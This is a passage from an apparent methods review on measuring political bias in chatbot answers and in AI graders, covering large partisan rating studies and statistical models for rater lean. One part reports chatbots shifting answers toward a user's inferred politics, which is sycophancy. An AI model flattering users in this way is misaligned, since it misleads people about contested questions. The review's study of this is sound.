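In an earlier exercise, 20 annotators reviewed scores that Claude had already assigned and accepted 81% of them. Abboud and colleagues used those reviews to refine the grading prompt but did not treat them as independent evidence, because people who see a score first tend to shift their own judgement towards it.

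Macmillan-Scott and colleagues report the highest agreement between AI graders and people. Three members of the research team rated 200 answers, and the median of their ratings correlated at 0.85 with the median of the three AI graders' scores. The two medians were within one point for 95% of the answers but fell in the same category (for, against or neutral) for only 80.5%. This fits the earlier result that average shifts are more robust than counts of reversals.

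However, all 200 answers came from open-weight models. The AI graders agreed much less about answers from the three closed models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), and nobody compared their grades for those answers with human ratings. The 0.85 figure may therefore not apply to the closed models.

Fu and colleagues deliberately checked AI scores against human ratings in the condition where their AI graders agreed least. Three volunteers from their lab rated 100 responses, and the average human rating correlated at 0.626 with the average AI score, so the AI scores account for only about 39% of the variation in the human ratings. The check compared scores for single responses rather than shifts between conditions, so it doesn't test the assumption that the graders' bias cancels out.

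The eight people in these three checks were students, lab volunteers or members of the research teams, and none of the papers reports their politics. Even if the papers did, two or three raters per study would be too few to compare the AI graders' agreement with liberals and with conservatives.

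## Large samples of partisans rating chatbot answers

Two research teams had thousands of Americans rate chatbot answers and recorded each rater's politics. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked which party an answer favoured. Stray and colleagues asked, among other things, whether people approved of it. Both teams found that most models' default answers leaned left. They reached different conclusions about Grok, partly because they tested different models and used different methods.

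### Which party an answer favours

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments, or 18 each. People compared two answers at a time and said whether one was more biased, both were biased or neither was, and then gave the direction of the bias, as Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*.

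OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where negative scores favour Democrats. People perceived a left slant on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and people perceived a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and none on 21. If each judgment counts as −1, 0 or +1, o3 received 17 more "left" than "right" judgments per 100. This is a clear lean, though most people could still have seen no slant in a typical answer.

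The parties differed more over the size of the slant than over its direction. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats in seven, and that Republicans thought it was larger. Both parties rated the models from Elon Musk's xAI as the second most left-leaning. The hostile media effect could explain the gap between the parties, but not why Democrats also saw a left slant, because it would push their ratings the other way.

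The researchers also instructed the models to be neutral. The answers then contained more words such as "complex" and "sides", and people considered them less slanted and of higher quality. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the perceived left slant fell most among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models. On the death penalty, an Alibaba model's default answer called for abolition and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, while a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides when instructed to be neutral. These results concern perceptions, though, and an answer can also look more neutral because it leaves out a relevant fact.

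### Facts that look like slant

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall give two reasons to doubt that raters perceived slant in some answers only because true statements can sound partisan. Their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't resolve, and Democrats, Republicans and independents all perceived slant on many of them.

The point about values is convincing for the questions but less so for the answers. Whether to keep the death penalty is a question of values, but an answer may also include an empirical claim about whether executions deter murder. The topics also included tariffs, where much of the argument is about prices and jobs.

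The agreement between the parties is good evidence that people weren't simply punishing answers they disliked. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that they were reacting to facts, because a Democrat can call a true statement slanted because it helps the Democrats' case.

The differences between models are better evidence that facts alone didn't produce the slant. If they had, well-informed models should have looked about equally slanted on the same questions. But Gemini looked neutral on 21 topics and o3 on only three, and o3 is unlikely to have known so many more facts that help Democrats. The neutrality instruction also made answers look less slanted without changing what the models knew. However, the ratings can't rule out that the neutral-looking answers were vaguer. Hall told Harrison that the team planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and that even a just-the-facts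 tone might strike people as biased.

### Approval from both sides of an issue

Stray and colleagues define neutrality in terms of approval. They chose 20 issues and ten questions on each, based mostly on Reddit posts and ranging from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. Each question had eight answers of about 150 words. Five were default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side one paragraph.

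The 7,434 participants each considered four issues. For each issue, they stated their own position, read one answer without knowing which model had produced it, and responded to seven statements about the answer and the AI. The researchers released the resulting 208,152 ratings, along with the answers, as the PARETO dataset.

Participants count as liberal or conservative based on their position on each issue, not their party. A Republican who wants abortion to be legal in most cases counts as liberal on abortion and may count as conservative on gun control. Most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions on their four issues.

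The researchers converted the ratings to approval scores from 0 to 1. Their standard of neutrality is the answer with **maximum equal approval**:

**y\* = the answer y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|**

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores, and P is the Pareto frontier. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. In an invented example with four answers:

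| Answer | Conservative approval | Liberal approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 | Yes |
| B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |
| C | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 | Yes |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | No, because both sides prefer C |

Answer C has maximum equal approval. Both sides approve of answer D equally, but they prefer C. If answers didn't have to be on the frontier, one that everyone hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

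The table shows the results of the study, averaged over the 20 issues. The last two columns show the percentage of issues on which each kind of answer was on the frontier and on which it came closest to maximum equal approval:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
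| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| Liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

Each side's approval of balanced answers was only about 8% lower than its approval of arguments for its own position. The gap was larger on some issues, such as 14% for liberals on police funding. On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

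Of the five models' default answers, Grok's had the smallest average gap, close to zero, but they were on the frontier least often because other answers usually pleased both sides more. GPT's had the largest gap but were on the frontier most often, because liberals liked them so much.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.3, the overall gap for each kind of answer has a standard error of roughly 0.01. On that assumption, GPT's gap of 0.12 is clearly real, while Grok's gap of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero. The standard error for a single issue is about 0.04, so chance probably determined some of the winners on maximum equal approval.

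### Perceived bias as a yardstick

Ratings of approval, fairness and bias were all correlated, so Stray and colleagues treat them as measures of one thing. The statement "This AI response is biased against my view" had the weakest correlations with the others. They attribute this to its reversed wording, since agreeing with it is a criticism. But the statement also covers only bias against the participant's own view, so a conservative who reads a one-sided conservative argument can truthfully disagree with the statement. Participants rated all five statements about an answer on one screen, which may also have strengthened the correlations.

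On average, people rated the balanced answer no fairer than a one-sided argument for their own position, and its fairness score was up to 2% lower. A developer who surveyed only one side would therefore see no benefit in fairness ratings from including the other side's case. Maximum equal approval guards against this by requiring approval from both sides, and the one-sided arguments scored below 0.50 with people on the other side.

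Hall is more optimistic, concluding in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans on the whole don't want AI that echoes their views. In a second round of the survey, which covered models released by late summer 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave unslanted answers their highest quality ratings. This evidence is partly circular if the same people judged both slant and quality, because they may call the answers they like unslanted. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which answers were one-sided, and found only a modest preference for arguments from people's own side.

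Answers that flatter raters' views probably sway them less when they are asked which party an answer favours than when they are asked whether they approve of it. Many of the Democrats who reported a left slant presumably agreed with the answers they rated, and they would have had little reason to call those answers slanted if they had been reporting only their approval.

A chatbot's answers can also flatter the rater. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) notes that human evaluators tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their preferences plausibly teaches models to agree with whoever is asking. Participants in the study by Stray and colleagues rated answers to other people's questions, so the models could not adapt to the rater.

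In ordinary use, chatbots can adapt their answers to the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test with 160 ChatGPT users just before the November midterms. When ChatGPT could draw on its memory of earlier chats, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, as scored by two AI graders. People who rate their own chats are therefore rating slightly different answers depending on their politics.

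Raters' approval also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Stray and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose disputes about values, and that facts and values are hard to separate in most real controversies. They also expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which should make answers more accurate, though they acknowledge that this still needs testing. Participants' comments provide little support for it. Of the comments on disliked answers, only 4 to 6% complained of factual errors, while 45 to 60% complained of one-sidedness. The answers may have contained few errors, so a better test would deliberately add some and check which side noticed them.

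Hall accepts that facts or principles must sometimes outweigh perceptions of slant. One of Hall's examples is a 2024 answer in which Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more.

People's ratings may also reflect their expectations of a model rather than its performance. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people use one of six GPT or Claude models for three non-political tasks, such as drafting a message. Participants first read a web page that described the model accurately, as a more capable model, or as a less capable one. Before using the model, those who had read the "more capable" description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the "less capable" one. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, even though the description did not affect the quality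 of the work. Changes in people's impressions were related to whether the model had met their expectations, not to how well they had done the tasks.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that user ratings measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". This is a serious problem for any survey that asks people whether ChatGPT or Grok is biased, but much less so for the two large studies of political answers, because both hid the models' names. People in Stray and colleagues' study still knew they were rating an AI, and 12 to 16% of the comments on disliked answers expressed a general distrust of AI. Such distrust would lower every model's scores, but it would distort the gap between the sides only if it were more common on one side. Morabito and colleagues also measured general impressions of a model after a session of work, which may depend more on expectations than ratings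 of a single paragraph do.

### Why Grok's results differ

In the second round of their survey, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that people rated Grok the most left-leaning of the major models. A few months later, Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's grader. In 2026, Grok 4.1 was the only model in Stray and colleagues' study whose default answers had no liberal lean overall.

The two 2025 studies defined bias differently, which could explain why their results differ even if Grok had not changed. Anthropic measured whether a model helps both sides equally well when each asks, while Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured which party its answers to neutral questions favour. A model that wrote equally good essays for and against the death penalty, but recommended abolition when asked what the country should do, would pass Anthropic's test and still look left-leaning to the public.

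In Stray and colleagues' results, Grok had an average gap near zero but leaned liberal on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and conservative on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. A model that leaned 0.10 to the left on half the issues and 0.10 to the right on the other half would have an average gap of zero. Grok's average is therefore weak evidence that it was neutral on any particular issue.

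Some of the difference between the 2025 and 2026 results may be a real change in Grok's politics. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok questions from an ideology survey, according to a summary by FlowingData. xAI's updates moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about the government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues.

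The prompt can matter as much as the chatbot's version. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a retest of a Washington Post audit that had limited ChatGPT's answers to 30 words. The share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments fell to 62% without the limit, and to 34% without any of the audit's standing instructions. Stray and colleagues' limit of 150 words leaves more room to present a second side but is still much shorter than many chatbot answers.

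Web access can also have a large effect on how partisan a chatbot appears. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports on a study by the design studio Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, which covered nearly 500 American election contests. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of them, but without web access it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases.

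Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which researchers classified about 148,000 texts by six models and compared them with the positions of Sweden's parliamentary parties. Most models were near the middle, while Grok deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. The study defined neutrality as the middle of Swedish politics rather than equal approval among Americans, so its results can't confirm or contradict the American ones.

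Some of these tests isolated a single factor, such as the version of Grok or the length limit on ChatGPT's answers. But no study varied the version, the prompt and the definition in turn for Grok, so it is unclear how much each contributed to its different results. The rankings of the other models are a little more consistent. Anthropic's grader and Stray and colleagues' participants both placed Gemini, Grok and Claude ahead of GPT and Llama, if the participants' ratings are ranked by the size of the gap between the sides. But two random rankings of five models would have the same top three one time in ten, and most of the models had changed between the two tests.

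### AI graders and partisans on the same answers

A direct comparison would have AI graders and a politically balanced group of people score the same answers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did part of this in 2025 and found that language models were poor at judging whether people would perceive another model's answer as biased. Hall writes that AI grades of political bias "frequently diverge" from Americans' perceptions, but gives no figures and doesn't say whether the models' judgments were closer to Democrats' or Republicans'. Newer models may do better.

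Other comparisons are further from what is needed. Fu and colleagues' check used only three human raters, all lab volunteers. The OP-Bench benchmark, which takes 15 of its 60 questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's project, uses an AI grader to predict how well an answer would represent a particular person's view. Representation is a different quality from bias, and the scores are sensitive to the grader's instructions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the prompt to have the grader check whether an answer included a person's perspective among several, and acknowledges that this changed what the benchmark measures.

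No published study appears to report how closely AI graders' bias scores match those of liberals and of conservatives for the same chatbot answers, so it is unknown whether AI graders inherit either group's lean on this kind of text. PARETO provides the human ratings needed for this comparison, with 1,600 answers rated by both sides. Each answer has only about 19 raters, roughly nine per side, so a grader's scores would have to be compared with averages over many answers.

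## Statistical models that separate a rater's lean from the severity of the text

In the working model, a score is the sum of the text's severity, the rater's strictness, the rater's lean multiplied by the side the text favours, and noise. Several statistical methods can estimate these parts if raters score overlapping sets of texts. Two of them, generalizability theory and the many-facet Rasch model, have long been standard in educational testing. All the methods can measure how raters' leans differ, but without outside information none can detect a lean that every rater shares.

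### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources, such as texts, raters, prompts and repeated runs. The share from each source, or combination of sources, is called a variance component. For example, the texts × raters component measures how much raters disagree about which texts are more biased, after allowing for differences in strictness.

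The components produce two coefficients:

**ranking coefficient = text variance / (text variance + ranking error)**

**absolute coefficient = text variance / (text variance + ranking error + level error)**

Ranking error is variation that can change the order of the texts. Level error comes from differences in strictness between raters or prompts, which move all the scores up or down together. If raters are the only source of error, the reliability coefficients are the consistency and absolute-agreement ICCs. Generalizability theory can also include prompts and runs, and it predicts how much adding more of each would improve reliability.

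In an invented example, AI graders score chatbot answers from 1 to 5. To find the error in an average score, we divide each component by the number of graders, prompts or ratings that it is averaged over:

| Source | Variance | Error with one grader and one prompt | Error with three graders and two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 0.80 | none | none |
| Texts × graders | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
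| Texts × prompts | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Runs and other noise | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Graders' strictness | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Prompts' strictness | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| **Ranking coefficient** | | **0.80** | **0.93** |
| **Absolute coefficient** | | **0.40** | **0.66** |

Three graders with two prompts are good enough to rank the answers, but not to decide whether an answer exceeds a government agency's maximum score. Running one grader ten times with one prompt would barely help, giving coefficients of 0.85 and 0.41.

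### Where a political lean belongs

The table has no row for lean, so the texts × graders component includes differences in lean between graders. To separate them, a researcher has to record which side each text favours. If half the texts favour each side and differences in lean make up 0.09 of that component's 0.12, the graders' leans have a standard deviation of 0.3.

A panel's average lean matters little for ranking individual texts but a great deal for comparing the two sides, because it creates a false gap between them of twice its size. For three graders whose individual leans have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the false gap has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.3/√3, or about 0.35 points. Scoring another thousand texts with the same panel would not reduce it.

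If the researcher also knows the raters' politics, the analysis can separate four terms:

| Term | What it measures | Where an ordinary analysis puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Side | Any real difference in severity between the sides, plus the average lean of all raters | Text variance, as if it were all real |
| Rater politics × side | The difference between liberals' and conservatives' average leans | Texts × raters, as error |
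| Individual rater × side | How far each rater's lean differs from the group's average | Texts × raters, as error |
| Remaining texts × raters | Disagreements unrelated to side | Texts × raters, as error |

The second term directly tests whether raters' politics affect their bias ratings. Estimating it requires several raters from each group, because with only one liberal and one conservative it can't be separated from the third term.

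*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied generalizability theory to political ratings, but its model had no term for political side. Three AI graders used a five-point scale to rate how conservative 150 chatbot answers were. Each grader rated every answer eight times under each combination of five prompt wordings and three randomness settings, for a total of 54,000 ratings. Differences between answers on the same area of politics accounted for 72.4% of the variance, the interaction between answers and graders for 12.8%, and the graders' overall levels for only 1.7%.

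These graders agreed well on which answers were more conservative, but the components would be the same if all three had placed every answer half a point too far to the right.

The results also varied with the scoring format. When the graders compared answers in pairs, differences between answers made up only 13.1% of the variance, while the interaction between texts and graders rose to 29.7% and the graders' overall levels to 20.7%. Messing warns that the two versions differed in more than the scoring format. In a pilot, the graders also picked the second answer about 81% of the time, so some of their disagreement may have come from position bias.

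Ignoring the choice of grader and prompt can make results look far too certain. For the five-point ratings, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the target value only 49% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for these choices.

### How many prompts, models and runs

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on generalizability theory, works through the planning of a rating study. The data are simulated and not political. They represent 120 English learners' written requests for a deadline extension, which three models score with four prompt wordings and five runs each. Across repeated runs of a single model and prompt, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94. The coefficients were much lower once Kishore counted the choice of model and prompt as a source of error:

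| Prompts | Models | Runs | Ratings per text | Ranking coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Kishore chose the size of each effect, so these numbers can't be applied directly to political ratings. A team could run a small pilot on chatbot answers and put the resulting variance components into the same formulas. The team would need to include more than three models to learn much about models in general. In the tutorial, the estimated variance in strictness between models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.020 to 4.136.

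A team can avoid this difficulty by limiting its conclusions to the models it used. The ranking coefficient for four prompts and three models then rises from 0.93 to 0.98, because disagreement with models outside the panel no longer counts as error.

Kishore also made the simulated models reward longer texts, which the simulated human raters did not do. The models' average still correlated with the human average at 0.88 and met every conventional standard of agreement. The bias even inflated the models' reliability, because it made the texts look more different from one another. Kishore detected it by testing whether the gap between the models' scores and the human scores grew with length. The same test works for political lean, with side in place of length:

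**AI score − average human score = constant + b × side + noise**

Here b is the AI grader's lean minus the average lean of the human raters. A b of zero could therefore mean that both are even-handed or that they share a lean.

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) used 120 real texts written by American students of Chinese. Two human raters were more reliable overall than seven AI raters, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability. A combined score for political texts could also be more reliable but still have a political lean.

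### The many-facet Rasch model

Generalizability theory estimates how much raters differ as a group. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's strictness. For bias ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, it can take this form:

**log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = severity of the text + strictness of the rater − threshold for score k**

The units are logits, or logarithms of odds. If one rater is one logit stricter than another, the stricter rater's odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring scores are about 2.7 times the other rater's. Each score has its own threshold, so the step from 1 to 2 can differ in size from the step from 4 to 5.

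Software searches for the severities, strictnesses and thresholds that make the observed scores most probable. If a rater gives a 4 to texts that most others score 3, the model estimates a high strictness for that rater. It then adjusts for this when estimating the severity of texts that the strict rater scored and others did not. This adjustment depends on raters having scored some of the same texts. If liberals score one set of texts and conservatives score a separate set, the model can't distinguish a stricter group from a more biased set of texts.

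Adding an interaction term makes it possible to test for a lean:

**log(probability of score k / probability of score k − 1) = severity + strictness + lean × side − threshold for score k**

Estimating a rater's lean amounts to estimating their strictness separately for texts that favour each side. Suppose a rater's strictness is 0.9 logits on right-favouring texts and 0.3 on left-favouring ones. Their overall strictness is the average, 0.6, and their lean is half the difference, 0.3. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, the difference of 0.6 is about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is unlikely to happen by chance. A study that tests dozens of raters needs a stricter threshold, because a few will show large differences by chance.

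This method estimates a rater's lean relative to the other raters. In a panel of ten liberals with the same lean, every rater's interaction would be close to zero, and the right-favouring texts would appear more biased.

### What the audit of AI essay graders adds

In the August 2026 audit of AI essay graders, Sunkavalli used both generalizability theory and the Rasch model, and preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses. Strictness lowers essay marks but raises bias scores. Eleven of the 12 models were stricter than the human reference on the Portuguese essays. On the scale of 0 to 1000, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the reference and the strictest 189 points below. Yet every model's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer comparing only correlations would have thought the models nearly interchangeable.

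Differences in strictness between models accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Portuguese scores. Calculated from the published variance components, a single score from a single model has a ranking coefficient of about 0.72 and an absolute coefficient of about 0.60.

The audit also examined halo, which occurs when a grader's general impression of a text affects its scores on separate criteria. The preregistered comparison, which used different essays and rubrics for the models and the trained human raters, suggested that the models had at least as much halo as the humans. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same traits of the same essays as the human raters, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

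Asking for each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect. This would be easy to test on a grader like OpenAI's, which scores five kinds of bias in one response. If the grader's reaction to an answer's politics raises all five scores together, separate calls might weaken that effect, but they would not remove a lean that affects each criterion on its own.

Strictness changed in all five comparisons between model versions, but not always in the same direction. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 45 points more lenient than Sonnet 4, while Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5. Agreement with human scores also clearly changed in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had predicted that strictness would change without affecting agreement. Having both versions score the same 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts in strictness.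 Detecting the smallest, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

A developer could monitor a political bias grader in the same way, with a fixed set of answers, some favouring the left and some the right. The developer should check the two groups separately, because an update that raised scores for right-favouring answers by 0.05 and lowered them for left-favouring ones by 0.05 would leave the overall average unchanged.

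The audit's closest parallel to a political lean is a comparison between languages. Compared with human raters, five of the 11 models tested in both languages were notably stricter or more lenient on one set of essays than on the other. The rubrics and students also differed, so language may not be the cause. A correction that works for one kind of text may still fail for another, so a bias grader calibrated only on left-favouring answers could misjudge right-favouring ones.

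The audit does not measure how large political leans are. It also shows a weakness of the Rasch model, which treats ratings as independent once it has accounted for the text, the rater and the criterion. The AI scores were much more predictable than independent ratings would be, so Sunkavalli checked the conclusions about strictness against simple averages.

### A Bayesian model with grader type and political side

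The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published a more flexible approach in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses Bayesian regression to study AI graders, called autograders in the paper. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity, called a prior, and the data narrow that range. All of the paper's examples use simulated data, and none concerns politics.

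One of their models treats each grader as a member of a group, either human or AI. Another tests whether graders favour particular chatbots. Combining the two ideas, dividing the humans by politics and replacing the chatbot with the side of the text gives a model for bias ratings:

**score ~ OrderedLogistic(φ, cut-offs)**

**φ = severity of the text + strictness of the rater + lean of the rater × side of the text**

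**strictness of the rater ~ Normal(average strictness of the group, spread of strictness in the group)**

**lean of the rater ~ Normal(average lean of the group, spread of leans in the group)**

The symbol ~ means "follows this distribution". φ is a position on a continuous scale, and the cut-offs divide that scale into the scores raters give. The groups are liberals, conservatives and AI graders.

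Grouping the raters helps when some have scored only a few texts. The model pulls their estimates towards the group average, so one odd rating doesn't make a person look like an extreme partisan. Three AI graders would still be too few to estimate how much AI graders in general vary.

The results give the probability that the AI graders inherit the liberals' lean. The software produces thousands of sets of plausible values. If the AI graders' average lean has the same sign as the liberals' in 90% of the sets, the probability of inheritance is 90%, given the model's assumptions. If it is also larger in 30% of the sets, the probability of amplification is 30%. These probabilities account for the uncertainty in estimating human lean from only forty annotators.

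Dubois and colleagues also show how to find out why raters disagree. In one simulated dataset, alpha was below zero, but it rose substantially when they removed each grader's average strictness from the model's predictions. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from differences in strictness. Removing the raters' leans in the same way would show how much of their disagreement is political.

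### Community Notes and unknown viewpoints

The previous models need to know which side each text favours. The algorithm behind Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checking system on X, learns viewpoints from the ratings themselves. Users write notes to appear beneath posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. *Birdwatch* (2022), which uses the system's original name, describes the method, called matrix factorization:

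**predicted rating = overall average + leniency of the rater + helpfulness of the note + viewpoint of the rater × viewpoint of the note**

This has almost the same structure as the working model. Leniency corresponds to the working model's strictness, helpfulness to its severity, the rater's viewpoint to its lean, and the note's viewpoint to its side. The algorithm finds the values that best reproduce the ratings, without using self-reported politics.

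*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that when people with one viewpoint approve of a note and people with the other reject it, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the pattern, so the note's helpfulness estimate stays low. When both groups approve, their viewpoints can't explain the agreement, and the estimate rises. In the original system, a note needed a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to be labeled "helpful". According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the current system also requires the note's own viewpoint to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

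For bias ratings, the algorithm could separate the severity both sides perceive from the part they dispute. Suppose nine liberals give an answer 0.20 and one conservative gives it 0.80. The plain average is 0.26, close to the liberals' score because they make up most of the panel. If liberals have a viewpoint of −1 and conservatives +1, the formula fits these scores by giving the answer a severity of 0.50 and a viewpoint of 0.30.

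But the formula doesn't determine where zero lies on the viewpoint scale. If zero is the average rater's viewpoint, the liberals are at −0.2 and the conservative is at 1.8. A severity of 0.26, the plain average, then fits the same scores equally well. The correction for a lopsided panel works only if zero is midway between the two groups. Researchers who know their raters' politics can set zero there, but doing so assumes that the midpoint is neutral.

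Community Notes can reasonably withhold a note that only one side finds helpful. A bias study should be more reluctant to dismiss bias that only one side perceives, because a conservative may be right about an omission that nine liberals missed. The study should report the viewpoint estimate alongside severity so that disputed answers remain visible. The Community Notes algorithm also uses a single viewpoint dimension, so it would miss leans that vary by issue.

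### A lean that every rater shares

The main objection to all these models is that they can't distinguish a lean shared by every rater from a real difference between the texts. The scores from the deportation example show why. The table gives three explanations, each of which reproduces all six scores exactly, with the raters' strictness unchanged:

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 | Explanation 3 |
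|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of left-favouring answer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Severity of right-favouring answer | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Liberal's lean | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Conservative's lean | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| AI grader's lean | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

In the first explanation, the AI grader leans the same way as the liberal, but half as much. In the second it has no lean, and in the third it leans the same way as the conservative. More ratings of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, because raising the severity of right-favouring texts and lowering that of left-favouring ones by the same amount can always be offset by changing every rater's lean.

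The objection is correct, but the models are still useful. In all three explanations, the AI grader's lean is 0.05 below the liberal's and 0.20 above the conservative's, and differences like these are enough to show that politics affects ratings. But a claim that an AI grader inherits a lean depends on where zero is.

Bayesian models can hide the problem because they always produce an estimate. If the researcher gives the same prior, centred on zero, to both the shared lean and the real difference between the sides, the model will attribute roughly half of the observed gap to each. The split comes entirely from the prior, however many ratings the model receives.

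Adding raters who share the lean doesn't help either. Messing notes that separating real differences between texts from error requires an external anchor.

### Anchors and their assumptions

An anchor is outside information that fixes the zero point for lean. Each possible anchor depends on an assumption that the ratings alone can't confirm:

| Anchor | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
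| Mirror-image text pairs | The two texts in each pair are equally biased | One side's arguments have better evidence, or the writer is better at imitating one side |
| One text with different party cues | The cue does not change what the text means | A vague sentence really does mean something different coming from another party |
| Control answers with known severity | The people who set the severities were right | The authors of the controls have a lean of their own |
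| Balanced human samples | The leans of liberals and conservatives cancel out | One group has a stronger lean, or the sample is unrepresentative |
| Models tuned to be liberal and conservative | The two models are equally far from neutral | Training moves one further than the other |

Mirror-image pairs are probably the best starting point, because other people can inspect them and argue about whether the texts match. Their main weakness is that political disputes are not always symmetrical. If the evidence on a question strongly supports one side, two essays equally selective in form may not be equally misleading. Using many topics helps only if these differences favour each side about equally often.

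Swapping party cues on a single text avoids that difficulty, but it measures only the lean that the cue triggers. A grader could ignore party names and still be harsher on conservative arguments.

Control answers can anchor both the level of the scores and the lean, but a study needs many of them. *PoliticsBench* had only one balanced control answer, so it could not show whether the graders, the rubric or the answer itself was off-centre.

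A balanced human sample lets people on both sides see that they were represented, but its average lean may not be zero. If the first explanation of the deportation scores is right, treating the average lean of the liberal and the conservative, −0.025, as neutral would put the AI grader's lean at +0.075 instead of +0.05.

High reliability doesn't validate a human anchor. In one of Messing's tests, nine people judged which country 50 chatbot answers favoured. They often disagreed (alpha was 0.38), but their averages were reliable, with an ICC of 0.85. Another nine people like them would probably produce similar averages, but those averages could still be biased toward one country. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) notes that human labels are imperfect, so an AI grader can agree with them more closely without becoming more accurate.

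The last anchor in the table adapts an idea from *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned liberal and conservative versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, and used them to calibrate a 105-item test of models' own ideology. Similar models could serve as graders with known politics, and the scale's zero point would be halfway between them. But Graham and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning training can move a model by different amounts, so the midpoint may not be neutral.

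Since every anchor can fail, a study should use at least two with different weaknesses and report the AI grader's lean under each. If mirror-image pairs give +0.05 and a balanced human sample gives +0.04, the estimate doesn't depend much on either assumption. If they give +0.05 and −0.05, even the direction of the lean is uncertain. The study can also report how large an error in an anchor would change the conclusion. In the deportation example, the AI grader's lean of +0.05 disappears if the right-favouring answer is really 0.10 more biased than its mirror image.

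## Choosing a panel: who sits on it, how many and how scores are combined

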